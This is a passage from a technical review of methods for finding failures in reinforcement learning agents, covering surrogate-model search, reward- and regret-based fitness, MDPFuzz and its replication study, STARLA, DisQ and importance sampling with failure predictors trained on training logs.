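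Running one scenario takes five to ten minutes, so SAMOTA fits cheap statistical models that predict the degree of violation for each requirement not yet violated. It works in two stages, which it repeats until time runs out:

1. A global search fits three types of model to all the scenarios run so far and combines their predictions. A genetic algorithm uses the predictions as fitness. SAMOTA then runs the scenario with the highest predicted violation for each requirement, and also the one on which the models disagree most, because its result will improve them most.
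2. A local search takes the highest-scoring 20% of past scenarios for each requirement, groups similar ones together, and fits a separate model to each group. It runs the best predicted scenario from each.

The model types are Kriging, which interpolates between known results and estimates its own error; polynomial regression; and radial basis function networks, which add up bump-shaped functions. Xu and colleagues use all three as baselines for their predictor.

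Ul Haq and colleagues compared SAMOTA with random search and with two genetic algorithms, MOSA and FITEST, which also keep one score per requirement but run the simulator for every candidate. They ran each method 20 times, for two hours each time, and measured the share of the six requirements for which it found violations. When SAMOTA started with no data, a randomly chosen SAMOTA run had an 81% chance of beating a randomly chosen run of random search, counting ties as half. The chance was 75% against MOSA and 74% against FITEST.

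MOSA and FITEST did not do significantly better than random search, even though they used the margins to guide their search. They completed only about five generations in two hours, too few for the margins to help, while SAMOTA completed over 800 by using predictions. Ul Haq and colleagues would expect the gap to narrow if the searches had much more time.

SAMOTA's models also need data. When it started from nothing, SAMOTA was behind MOSA for the first 40 minutes. With an initial set of scenarios it led from the beginning, but by the end of the two-hour budget the initial data made no significant difference. Ul Haq and colleagues had built that set for their earlier experiments, and it contained 587 scenarios. At five to ten minutes each, running them one after another would take 49 to 98 hours. A team that already has results from earlier tests can reuse them, but any other team would need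 far longer than the two-hour budget to produce them.

### Failures with no natural distance

Some failures have no obvious physical margin. A traffic light is either red or green, and a car that runs a red light breaks the rule whether it is going 20 miles per hour or 50. A tester could score the car's distance past the stop line while the light is red, but a car that arrives on green would need another score, such as how many seconds remained before the light changed.

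Time can serve as a margin in such cases. Suppose two cars in Parking both stop exactly in the centre of their slots, one after 40 steps and the other after 99, with a limit of 100. A distance-based score is the same for both. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) uses time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. A measure of this kind gives margins of 60 steps and 1 step, so the slower car is closer to failing.

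When no miss distance is available, Lee and colleagues suggest a large constant penalty, but every run without a failure then gets the same penalty, which creates the same plateau as a pass-or-fail result. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) instead uses states that experts consider critical to help direct adaptive stress testing.

Sometimes there is a quantity to measure but no agreed threshold. *On the Benefits of Semi-Supervised Test Case Generation for Simulation Models* (2023) points out that SAMOTA needs people to define what counts as a violation. Its experiments used the scores of a randomly generated candidate instead, and counted an objective as covered when the search found a higher score. This lets the search run without agreed thresholds, but the system's behavior may still be acceptable in a test that exceeds the random candidate's score.

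A margin can also give too little warning. A walking robot's abdomen might stay at a normal height until the robot loses its balance, then drop to the ground. Nearly all passing runs would have similar height margins, and few would be near falls. Body tilt might give an earlier signal, but the tester would have to know to measure it.

### Near misses that the agent handles safely

A small margin can be a normal part of the task. To park between two cars, an agent may have to pass within 20 centimetres of each, and a skilled agent can do this every time. A search that minimises the gap will keep returning slots with cars on both sides, because the geometry alone guarantees a low score. The agent might instead have trouble with an awkward starting angle in an almost empty car park, where the gaps are larger. The low score between parked cars is the harmless dip from the one-parameter example,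 and rescaling can't remove it because the score contains only one quantity.

One remedy is to compare the agent with another system on the same test. Lee and colleagues developed a version of adaptive stress testing that runs two systems side by side and rewards the adversary for bringing the tested system close to failure while the baseline stays far from it. Apart from the bonuses and likelihoods, the reward is the baseline's miss distance minus the tested system's. They intended it for comparing two versions of a system, but the subtraction also cancels closeness that the test makes unavoidable. If the agent leaves 20 centimetres in a tight slot and the baseline leaves 25, the difference is only 5. If the agent leaves 50 centimetres in an open car park where the baseline leaves 150, the difference is 100, so the search concentrates on the car park.

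Lee and colleagues used this method to look for encounters in which ACAS X allowed a near collision and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. They searched 2,700 starting situations, with 3,000 pairs of simulated runs for each, and kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each situation. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained such a failure, from only 10 starting situations. When they searched for near collisions that TCAS allowed and ACAS X did not, they found 39, from 22 starting situations. The comparison is not exact, because once the two systems give different instructions, the same random seeds can produce different pilot behaviour. The method also gives a low score to failures that the agent shares with its baseline, so it can't find them.

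## Reward, value and the agent's uncertainty as warning signs

Margins take work to design, and the tester has to decide how to weigh one against another. The return is easier to obtain. The developers have already written a reward function to train the agent, and the simulator computes the reward at every step, so the tester only has to add up the rewards. The return usually varies among passing episodes, and computing it requires no access to the agent's network. As with a measured margin, every candidate still needs a simulator run.

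A search that minimises the return assumes that a lower return means the agent came closer to failing. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) relies on this assumption, stating that a low return suggests a high risk of catastrophic failure. But a reward function scores the whole task, including speed and progress, so an agent can get a low return without being in any danger.

### A safe run that scores worse than a crash

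Suppose the reward in Parking is a penalty at every step for distance from the goal slot, with a further penalty of 5 for a collision and, for now, no bonus for parking. One car needs a long manoeuvre and parks safely after 60 steps, with an average distance penalty of 0.3 per step. Another hits a parked car after 10 steps, while still far from its slot, with an average distance penalty of 0.5. A third gets close to its slot but clips the neighbouring car after 60 steps, with an average distance penalty of 0.1.

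| Episode | Return | Average per step |
|---|---|---|
| Parks after 60 steps | −18 | −0.30 |
| Crashes after 10 steps | −10 | −1.00 |
| Crashes after 60 steps | −11 | −0.18 |

The safe run has the lowest return, so a search for low returns would look for more starts that lead to long manoeuvres like it and neglect the areas where the agent crashes. Dividing the return by the number of steps gives the quick crash a lower score than the safe run, but it gives the late crash the highest score of the three.

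A parking bonus of more than 8, or a collision penalty of more than 13, would give the quick crash a lower return than the safe run. For every crash to score below every passing run, the collision penalty has to exceed the largest total penalty a safe run can collect, which is 50 if an episode lasts up to 100 steps and each step subtracts up to 0.5. But no passing run incurs the collision penalty, so raising it wouldn't make the returns of passing runs reflect near misses. Those returns would still depend only on distance and time. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest that a search would be guided better by a reward that penalizes driving close to other vehicles, which has a margin built into it.

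Zolfagharian and colleagues' own experiments include a task where return and failure are barely related. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns one point for every step that the pole stays up. They count an episode as a failure only if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, because leaving the track could cause damage, and they treat a fallen pole as a normal ending. A pole that falls at step 40 gives a return of 40 and no failure, while a cart that leaves the track at step 150 gives a return of 150 and a failure. In their version of MountainCar, the agent loses a point per step, so driving off the left edge early would normally score better than a slow, safe climb, but they gave that ending the lowest reward.

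### MDPFuzz step by step

Fuzzing is a way of testing software by running it on many randomly altered inputs and keeping the promising ones for further alteration. MDPFuzz applies this to agents and uses the return to decide what is promising:

1. It draws random starting configurations for two hours, runs the agent on each, and stores them in a pool.
2. It runs the agent again from a slightly altered copy of each start and computes the start's sensitivity, $E = |r - r_\Delta| / \lVert\Delta\rVert$, where $r$ and $r_\Delta$ are the two returns and $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the size of the alteration.
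3. It picks a start from the pool, with probability proportional to sensitivity.
4. It makes a small random change to that start, checks that the result is valid, and runs the agent on it.
5. If the agent crashes, it records the start as a failure. Otherwise it adds the new start to the pool if the return is lower than the parent's, or if the episode passed through an unusual sequence of states.

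Steps 3 to 5 repeat for 12 hours, and each start that enters the pool gets its own sensitivity score. For example, if a change of size 0.1 lowers the return from 50 to 42, the sensitivity is 80. If the same change lowers the return only to 49, the sensitivity is 10, and the search is one-eighth as likely to pick that start.

Sensitivity roughly measures whether a small change to the configuration would cause a failure, which a physical margin doesn't measure directly. It is rough because it is based on only one random change, so it can miss a nearby failure in another direction. In a random simulator, the two returns would differ somewhat even without any change, so part of the score is noise.

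MDPFuzz reduces the parking problem by comparing each new start only with its own parent. Two starts a few centimetres apart require about the same drive, so a lower return is more likely to reflect a problem with the policy. The search can still drift towards more distant starts, because moving the car slightly further from its slot also lowers the return, and every such change qualifies the new start for the pool.

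The other route into the pool is a coverage measure, which estimates how unusual an episode is compared with those already seen. Comparing a new episode with 1,000 stored ones took Pang and colleagues 54 seconds. They instead fit two Gaussian mixtures, each of which describes past data as a sum of bell-shaped clouds with different centres and spreads. One mixture estimates the density $p(s_t)$ of single states, and the other estimates the density of pairs of consecutive states. Since the next state in these tasks depends only on the present state and action, they can build the density of a whole episode of $M$ states from these two:

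$$d = p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{M-2} \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

A low density means that few past episodes resemble the new one. In the paper's example, a new episode has a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so MDPFuzz adds its starting state to the pool. It then updates the mixtures with the new episode, which raises that episode's density to 0.048, and similar episodes no longer count as unusual. The calculation takes a quarter of a second regardless of the pool's size.

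Pang and colleagues tested five models. In 12 hours, MDPFuzz found an average of 162 crashes for a reinforcement learning driver in CARLA, from about 3,500 altered starts. For a neural-network version of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, it found 136 from about 161,500. They did not run random testing as a baseline, but they mention that two hours of random sampling for the CARLA driver produced one crash. They also report that MDPFuzz found fewer crashes without the coverage measure. On ACAS Xu, the version without coverage stopped finding new crashes after about four hours and then ran out of starts to alter, while the full version found 37 more.

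### What the replication found

*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) found serious faults in the original MDPFuzz code. In a task where three agents navigate together, the program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The simulator changed that state as the episode ran, so the pool filled with final states, some of which were already crashes. In a task with a walking robot, about 20% of the alterations changed nothing.

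The code for the comparison with and without coverage included the version without it for only one task, and that version still calculated coverage but ignored the result. When Mazouni and colleagues asked about the missing versions, Pang and colleagues suggested changing only the line that decides what enters the pool. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that the original experiments also calculated coverage without using it. If so, the version without coverage spent much of its 12 hours on that calculation.

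They corrected the faults and repeated the comparison on four tasks. The version without coverage found more failures than the full version on every task except CARLA. On those three tasks, it took less than six hours to run as many tests as the full version ran in the whole campaign.

They then rewrote both versions from the published description, added three tasks, and gave each method 5,000 tests, so that slow calculations no longer reduced the number of tests. The version without coverage found at least as many failures on all seven tasks, including 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA. Coverage also more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA, where the simulator is so slow that the extra calculation matters little. They tried 20 combinations of the mixture settings and found none that justified using coverage.

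The formula may explain part of this. A density, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1. If each of 100 factors is 0.5, the product is about $10^{-30}$, and if each is 2, it is about $10^{30}$. Mazouni and colleagues saw that most values were either close to zero or infinite, so the measure works almost like a yes-or-no flag. The result is evidence against this measure of novelty but little evidence about others, such as the one in the later fuzzer CureFuzz.

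The replication found more support for using the return. The version without coverage, guided only by the return, beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. Some of that advantage may come from the way the fuzzer generates its tests, because the experiment did not include a fuzzer that altered starts without looking at the return. The seventh task was Lunar Lander, where the agent fails on about 0.5% of starts, the lowest rate of the seven. Mazouni and colleagues ran the agent from four million evenly spaced starts and found that the failures were concentrated in certain regions. This should have favoured a guided search, but the fuzzers did no better than random testing, even though rare failures are the main reason to use a search. MDPFuzz is still a baseline in comparisons from 2026.

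### STARLA and the agent's certainty

Zolfagharian and colleagues use two warning signs in addition to the return. Their method, STARLA, uses a genetic algorithm whose candidates are whole episodes, recorded as sequences of states and actions, instead of starting configurations. It begins with episodes from random runs of the agent. Crossover cuts two episodes at points where the agent was in a similar situation and joins the beginning of one to the end of the other. For example, if the agent's car came up behind a slow lorry in both episodes, STARLA can join the approach from one to the overtaking manoeuvre from the other. Crossover doesn't run the simulator, so the joined episode is a guess about what the agent might do. Mutation alters one state partway through an episode, for example by changing the pole's angle in a pole-balancing task, and runs the agent from there. This makes it a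 broader test than changing the starting conditions.

To decide which situations are similar, STARLA uses the agent's Q-values. A Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the return it will get if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. STARLA divides each Q-value by a bucket size $d$ and rounds up, which gives a bucket number:

$$b(s,a) = \lceil Q(s,a)/d \rceil$$

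It treats two states as the same abstract state if their bucket numbers match for every action.

With $d = 1$, if a state's two actions have Q-values of 12.3 and 11.8, these round up to 13 and 12. Q-values of 12.9 and 11.2 in a second state round up to the same pair, so the two states count as one. A third state with 13.1 and 11.2 rounds up to 14 and 12 and falls into a different bucket, even though its Q-values are closer to the second state's than the first state's are.

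The search then minimises three fitness functions:

- **Return.** This has the weaknesses described above.
- **Predicted safety.** This is $1 - P(\text{failure})$, where a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, predicts the failure probability from the abstract states that occur in the episode.
- **Certainty.** This is the average gap between the probability of the action the agent chose and that of its next choice:

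$$f_3(e) = \frac{1}{|e|}\sum_{i=1}^{|e|}\left(P(a_i \mid s_i) - \max_{a \neq a_i} P(a \mid s_i)\right)$$

If an agent picks "left" with probability 0.51 and "right" with probability 0.49, its certainty at that step is the difference, 0.02. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, it would be 0.90. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that episodes in which the agent is uncertain are good candidates for mutation, because a small change can easily make it choose a different action.

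An agent can be uncertain even when it is in no danger. When the pole in the cart-pole task is upright and still, pushing left is about as good as pushing right, so the agent may be least certain about which way to push when it is safest. It can also be confident and wrong, especially in a situation unlike any it met in training.

The failure predictor's performance depends heavily on the bucket size. The Cart-Pole data contained about 250,000 distinct states. With very small buckets, 195,073 abstract states remained, and the predictor was right 63% of the time, slightly less than the 65% it would get by calling every episode safe. With $d = 1$, only 1,035 abstract states remained, and both precision and recall reached 97%. With four abstract states, accuracy fell to 77% because very different situations were grouped together.

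The model takes the whole episode as input, including the end, so its 97% comes partly from detecting failures that have already happened. It doesn't mean that the model can predict failures from the start of an episode. One of the rules that Zolfagharian and colleagues extracted from the failing episodes describes a cart close to the right-hand edge with the pole leaning far to the right, when the agent can keep the pole up only by driving off the track.

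STARLA uses MOSA, one of the genetic algorithms in the SAMOTA comparison, to improve the three scores separately. It keeps an episode if at least one score passes a threshold, such as a return of 70 or less in Cart-Pole, a predicted failure probability of 95%, or a certainty of 0.04. At the end, it runs these episodes to check whether the agent really fails. If the agent chooses a different action from the recorded one, STARLA replaces what the agent observes with the recorded state, and it discards the episode if the action still differs. Some confirmed failures may therefore depend on a substituted observation, so running the agent from the same start might not reproduce them.

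Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with random testing in two ways. One comparison left the initial random episodes out of the budget, as might be done if another team had already run them, and the other included them.

| Task | Initial episodes | Episodes run | Failures, STARLA | Failures, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart-Pole | counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
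| MountainCar | free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| MountainCar | counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

STARLA found between 11% and 32% more failures than random testing. But these agents fail so often that a tester would hardly need a search. In the runs with free initial episodes, random testing found a failure in about one episode in three in Cart-Pole and one in eight in MountainCar. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect far fewer failures in real agents, and the experiment doesn't show whether STARLA's advantage would grow or disappear in that case. The predictor might also be worse with few failures to learn from. The search took 89 minutes on average in Cart-Pole, and Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that random testing could do better where simulation is fast. They also tested the three fitness functions only together, so the contribution of the agent's uncertainty is unknown.

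### When several agents share one return

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) uses the return to test teams of agents. In Simple Spread, one of its tasks, the agents share a reward and have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. A genetic algorithm changes the agents' starting positions, with the negated return as fitness, so a lower return gives a higher fitness.

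An episode counts as a failure if its return is among the lowest 5% that random testing produced. A lower return is then closer to failure by definition, since the search and the failure condition use the same number. Gross and colleagues separately checked whether a low return means that something unsafe happened. In Simple Spread with two agents that share one network, agents collided in 22.1% of failing episodes and in 15.9% of the others. When each agent had its own network, the figures were 47.6% and 21.7%. Collisions were therefore more common in failing episodes, but most failing episodes had none, and many collisions happened in episodes that passed.

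Gross and colleagues also point out that the return can't show whether the agents failed to coordinate or one of them acted badly. Suppose two agents head for the same landmark and leave the other uncovered. Each choice would have been sensible if the partner had gone elsewhere. In another episode, one agent covers its landmark and the other stands still. The team can get the same low return in both cases, but the developers would need to fix different problems.

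Gross and colleagues look for coordination failures by comparing the agents' expectations. Agents that share a reward should predict roughly the same return from the same situation. If one agent's highest Q-value is 100 and the other's is 20, the gap is 80, and at least one of them is badly wrong. With more than two agents, they add up the gaps between all pairs. Their method, DisQ, computes this sum at the start of an episode and runs the test only if the sum exceeds a threshold, which they set so that about one start in ten qualifies. The check takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation. The table gives the share of executed episodes that failed in some of their tasks. (In Speaker Listener, one agent tells another which landmark to go to, and in Knight Wizard Zombies, two agents fight off zombies.)

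| Task | Random | Genetic | Random with DisQ | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 4 agents, shared network | 5.0% | 27.2% | 7.0% | 26.4% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, shared network | 5.0% | 20.7% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| Speaker Listener, separate networks | 5.0% | 10.8% | 11.4% | 22.7% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, shared network | 5.2% | 5.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% |

The negated return works well as fitness in some of these tasks and hardly at all in others. One reason is that the genetic algorithm controls only the agents' starting positions, while the simulator redraws everything else, such as the landmarks, for each episode. The starting positions account for 7.0% of the variation in return in Simple Spread with two agents and 0.4% in Knight Wizard Zombies. A low return in a single episode is therefore mostly due to the simulator's random draws, which offspring don't inherit.

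DisQ helps in Speaker Listener but removes most of the genetic algorithm's advantage in Simple Spread with three agents. It also can't find failures that the agents' Q-values don't reflect. In Knight Wizard Zombies with a shared network, 85% of failing episodes never showed a gap above the threshold. DisQ depends on good Q-value estimates. When Gross and colleagues applied it to partly trained agents with a shared network, it often selected fewer failures than random testing.

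### Regret and impossible tests

A search for low returns also favours tests that no policy could pass, such as parking in an occupied slot, because the agent drives around until time runs out and gets a very low return. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, report that choosing environments to minimise an agent's reward often produces unsolvable ones. They work on training, where a program generates levels for an agent to learn from, but a tester has the same problem. A common remedy in that field is to maximise regret, the difference between the best return that any policy could get on a configuration $x$ and the return that the agent gets:

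$$\mathrm{Regret}(x) = U(\pi^*_x, x) - U(\pi, x)$$

Here $U$ is the return, $\pi$ is the agent and $\pi^*_x$ is the best policy for $x$. If the slot is occupied and both the agent and the best policy get −30, the regret is 0, so the search does not favor that test.

Regret also corrects the order in the parking example. Suppose the long manoeuvre was nearly unavoidable, and the best policy would have got −17 where the agent got −18, so the regret is 1. In the other episode, the agent crashed after 10 steps with a return of −10. Suppose the best policy would have parked from the same start in 20 steps at −0.3 per step, for a return of −6. The regret is then 4, so the crash now ranks as worse.

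As *TRACED* (2025) notes, the best policy is unknown in complex environments, so researchers have to estimate regret. A tester with a second policy can run both and subtract the tested policy's total reward from the second's, much as Lee and colleagues compared two collision-avoidance systems. The best policy does at least as well as the second one, so this difference never exceeds the true regret, but it can be far smaller if the second policy also does badly on that test.

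Training methods usually avoid the second policy and use two estimates from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021). Both rely on the agent's value function $V(s)$, which predicts the return from state $s$. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the predicted value at each step from the highest return the agent has achieved on the configuration, then averages the differences. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which outcomes exceeded the agent's predictions, counting shortfalls as zero.

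Neither Maximum Monte Carlo nor positive value loss transfers easily to testing a finished agent. Suppose the agent predicts a return of −6 at the start and then crashes with −10. If the tester has run this configuration only once, the highest return so far is −10, and the Maximum Monte Carlo difference at the first step is −10 − (−6) = −4, although the true regret is 4. If the agent and simulator are deterministic, running the test again doesn't help, because the return will be the same. The estimate is more likely to work during training, when the agent keeps changing and may eventually succeed. But *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) points out that it still needs at least one run with a high return, which is unlikely on the hardest levels. Positive value loss has a more basic problem, because it discards results that are worse than the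 agent predicted, such as an unexpected crash.

Rutherford and colleagues measured how well the two estimates work in training. For an agent that steers a simulated robot around obstacles, they collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved, and compared each level's score with the agent's success rate. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate and did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn from a level. Positive value loss correlated weakly with how much the agent could learn, but it varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered also got high scores. A tester who used such scores could choose tests that the agent nearly always passes. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the agent's value predictions, since the robot sees only part of its surroundings. They found that the true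 regret worked well in settings simple enough to compute it.

One proposal replaces estimated regret with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a level. A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, and one that it solves 95% of the time scores about 0.05. Unsolvable levels score 0 because the agent never succeeds on them. That makes sense for training, but a tester also wants to find solvable levels on which the agent always fails, and those score 0 too. If the simulator and the agent are deterministic, $p$ is always 0 or 1, so every level scores 0.

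The 2026 paper instead derives a lower bound on the best possible return from the values along a single episode, so it doesn't need a successful run. The bound holds if the environment is deterministic and the value function is exact. A learned value function may overestimate the value of some states, which can make the estimated regret higher than the true regret. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes misestimating regret as a fundamental challenge.

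Even an exact measure of regret would inherit the reward's faults. If ignoring stop signs raises the return, the optimal policy ignores them, and an agent that drives through every one can have zero regret.

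## Failure probability learned from weaker versions of the agent

A tester can train a model to predict failure directly instead of relying on the reward. This is difficult when the agent rarely fails, because the model has few examples to learn from. The humanoid tested by Uesato and colleagues failed only about once in 110,000 episodes. But it failed far more often while it was still learning to stand, and the training log already contained those failures.

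Uesato and colleagues train their predictor on this log. They call this a continuation approach because the predictor learns how less robust versions of the agent fail and is then applied to the finished agent. DeepMind, where they did the work, calls the predictor an adversarial value function (DeepMind, 2019).

### From the log to a failure probability

Each logged episode supplies a configuration $x$ and an outcome $c$, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The predictor $f(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that should approximate the true failure probability $f_*(x)$. A standard way to train such a model is to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

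$$L = -\big[c \log f(x) + (1-c)\log(1-f(x))\big]$$

If the model predicts a failure probability of 0.01 and the episode fails, the loss is 4.6, compared with 0.7 for a prediction of 0.5. When three in ten similar configurations fail, predicting 0.3 gives the lowest average loss, so the model can learn a graded score from pass-or-fail labels.

However, a training log mixes the outcomes of many versions of the agent. An early version might crash on half of all tracks with a sharp bend, and the final version on one in a thousand. A predictor given only the track would estimate something in between. Uesato and colleagues therefore also give the predictor the stage of training and the amount of exploration noise, which is random variation added to the agent's actions during training so that it tries new things. To estimate how likely the finished agent is to fail on a track, they can set these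 inputs to the end of training and no noise.

The approach works best when training makes the agent safer everywhere in the same proportion. Uesato and colleagues use the example of a failure probability that splits into two factors,

$$f_*(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

where $g$ depends only on the configuration and $h$ only on the version of the agent, $\theta$. Suppose an early agent fails on 40% of sharp bends and 4% of gentle ones, and the final agent on 0.04% and 0.004%. Sharp bends are ten times as dangerous for both agents. Seeing ten failures on gentle bends takes about 250 episodes with the early agent and about 250,000 with the final one, so the early agent reveals the same ratio at a thousandth of the cost.

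### Searching for a failure

The simplest use of the predictor is to rank a batch of random configurations and run the agent on the one with the highest score. If the agent passes, the tester draws a new batch and tries again.

Suppose the agent fails once in 100,000 random episodes, but once in 100 on the configurations at the top of each batch. The search then needs about 100 simulator runs on average to find a failure, instead of 100,000.

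### Estimating the failure rate

A tester can't read the agent's failure rate off such a search. If one of 100 hand-picked configurations fails, the failure rate is not 1%, because the tester picked them for being dangerous. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws configurations from a distribution $Q$ that favours risky ones, and divides each failure by how many times more often $Q$ draws its configuration than the real distribution $P$ would:

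$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,c(x_i,Z_i)$$

If $Q$ draws a configuration five times as often as $P$, a failure there counts as a fifth of a failure. The $Q$ in the denominator cancels the $Q$ from which the tester draws, so the estimate equals the true failure rate on average. This holds for any $Q$ that has a nonzero chance of drawing each configuration that can fail.

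A hypothetical example shows the effect of a bad choice. There are 1,000 equally likely configurations. The agent fails in 9% of runs on 100 risky configurations and in one of every 900 runs on the other 900, so its overall failure rate is 1%.

The tester spends half of the runs on the 100 configurations that the predictor flags. A good predictor flags the 100 risky configurations, while a wrong one flags 100 of the safe ones. The last column gives the number of runs needed for a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. The standard error is the typical size of the estimate's error.

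| How the tester draws | Weight of a failure, flagged / unflagged | Average estimate | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 / 1 | 1% | 9,900 |
| Good predictor, 50% of runs on flagged | 0.2 / 1.8 | 1% | 3,500 |
| Wrong predictor, 50% of runs on flagged | 0.2 / 1.8 | 1% | 17,700 |
| Wrong predictor, 99% of runs on flagged | 0.1 / 90 | 1% | 890,000 |

All four estimates are right on average, but the last one is nearly useless. In about 90% of campaigns of 1,000 runs, none of the failures comes from an unflagged configuration, and the estimate is around 0.01%, a hundredth of the true rate. In the other 10%, at least one failure has a weight of 90, which raises the estimate to 9% or more. Most testers would therefore get an estimate that is far too low, with no sign that anything was wrong. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates can have high variance.

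Even a perfect predictor can be overused. The risky group accounts for 90% of all failures, so it might seem sensible to spend 90% of the runs there. That needs 9,900 runs, no fewer than random testing, because each failure in the safe group then has a weight of 9. Uesato and colleagues show that the best distribution follows the square root of the failure probability:

$$Q(x) \propto P(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)}$$

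A risky configuration in the example is 81 times as likely to fail as a safe one, so the tester should draw it nine times as often. Since there are nine times as many safe configurations, this splits the runs evenly between the two groups, as in the second row of the table. The reduction in runs is modest in this example because some failures are spread thinly over the safe group. If the predictor could identify 1% of configurations that contained all the failures, and the failure rate were far lower than 1%, the tester would need about a hundredth of the runs.

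A tester can also limit the damage from a wrong predictor by drawing some configurations at random. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for a share $\varepsilon$ of the draws and chooses the rest by risk. If all configurations are equally likely, no weight can then exceed $1/\varepsilon$. With one draw in ten at random, the largest possible weight is 10, and the wrong predictor in the last row would need about 90,000 runs instead of 890,000.

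The mixture helps less when the tester also chooses disturbances during the episode, as He and colleagues do for some robots, because the weights of the individual steps multiply. A weight of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a product of nearly 14,000. They also point out that dividing the weights by their total, a common way to control them, makes the estimate slightly biased for a finite number of runs, so they use the undivided weights for evaluation.

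### The 2018 experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested two agents that were typical of research at the time. One drove a car in the racing simulator TORCS. The configuration was the shape of the track, and the agent failed if the car hit a wall. The other was the standing humanoid, simulated in MuJoCo. Its configuration was the starting pose, and it failed if it fell.

Uesato and colleagues' main baseline was random testing, the standard method, which they call Vanilla Monte Carlo. According to the abstract, spending as much computation on testing as on training was sometimes not enough. With the learned predictor, they found failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than with random testing. DeepMind says this meant finding failures in minutes instead of days, including failures that random testing might have missed altogether.

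A second baseline, prioritised replay, reruns the configurations on which the agent failed during training. This is a tougher comparison than random testing because replay uses the same log as the predictor and needs no model. Replay can succeed only if the finished agent still fails on one of the recorded configurations, while a predictor can select new ones that resemble them. The headline speed-up is relative to random testing, so part of it comes from having a log of failures.

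The experiments cover two agents, both in simulation, and newer methods have found more failures than this kind of ranking. But Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, and later work built on the idea of learning from the training log.

### What the log has to get right

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in the same places as the finished one. This holds exactly for the bends in the example above, but training can also remove one weakness and leave another. An early driver might crash on every sharp bend, while the finished driver crashes only on long straights, where it goes too fast. A predictor trained mostly on early crashes would lead the tester to concentrate on bends.

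Training stage is also an imperfect measure of an agent's weakness. Uesato and colleagues found that robustness does not always improve as training continues, and Biagiola and Tonella saw their humanoid's performance drop after the initial phase of training. A failure recorded late in training may therefore come from a temporary lapse that is weak evidence of how the final agent will behave.

Some failures in the log can also result from the agent's random actions rather than from the configuration. Suppose a car is parking without difficulty when exploration noise turns the wheel sharply and the car hits the one next to it. The log records a failure for that layout, although the same agent would have parked without the noise. Biagiola and Tonella give this as one reason their predictor is only approximate. They also discard the earliest episodes, in which the agent acts almost at random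 and fails whatever the layout. Giving the predictor the noise level as an input, as Uesato and colleagues do, lets it learn how much noise raises the overall failure rate, but doesn't correct individual labels.

Both problems result in outdated labels. A recorded failure is outdated if the finished agent passes the same configuration. The only way to check is to run the finished agent on that configuration, but evaluations before 2026 generally assumed the recorded labels were correct.

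### Running the logged configurations again

When Xu and colleagues reran the logged configurations with the finished agents, 2.0% of the labels changed in Parking, 7.9% in Humanoid and 10.0% in DonkeyCar. These low rates overstate how reliable the logs are, because most labels are passes and most passes stayed passes. The failure labels, which matter most for a predictor, changed much more often.

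Xu and colleagues don't state what share of the recorded failures passed, but it follows from their other figures. In Parking, 1.4% of 4,547 rerun configurations failed, or about 64. Of these, 20 had passed during training, so about 44 had failed both times. Another 71 had failed during training and now passed. That makes about 115 recorded failures, of which 62% passed when the finished agent tried them. The same calculation for the other two gives:

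| Test bed | Configurations rerun | Labels changed | Recorded failures that now passed | Recorded passes that now failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 2.0% | about 62% | about 0.5% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 7.9% | about 60% | about 4% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 10.0% | about 38% | about 6% |

In Parking and Humanoid, most recorded failures did not recur when rerun, so a tester who only replayed the log would waste more than half of the runs.

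### How much of this is chance

The finished agent may have learned to handle a configuration on which an earlier version failed, or exploration noise may have caused the original failure. In a random simulator, the outcome may also differ between runs of the same agent.

The direction of the changes helps separate these explanations. If the agent hasn't changed and a configuration fails with probability $f$ on each run, the probability that it fails in the log and passes on the second run is $f(1-f)$. The probability that it passes in the log and fails on the second run is the same. Chance alone should therefore produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other.

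In Parking, 71 labels changed from fail to pass and 20 from pass to fail, a split far too uneven to be chance. Biagiola and Tonella also treat this simulator as deterministic, so the changes probably come from learning and exploration noise, though the counts can't show how much each contributed. In Humanoid, 439 labels changed from fail to pass and 406 from pass to fail. Chance would produce a difference of about this size among 845 changes, so simulator randomness could in principle explain nearly all of them. But an agent that improved on some poses and got worse on about as many others would give the same counts.

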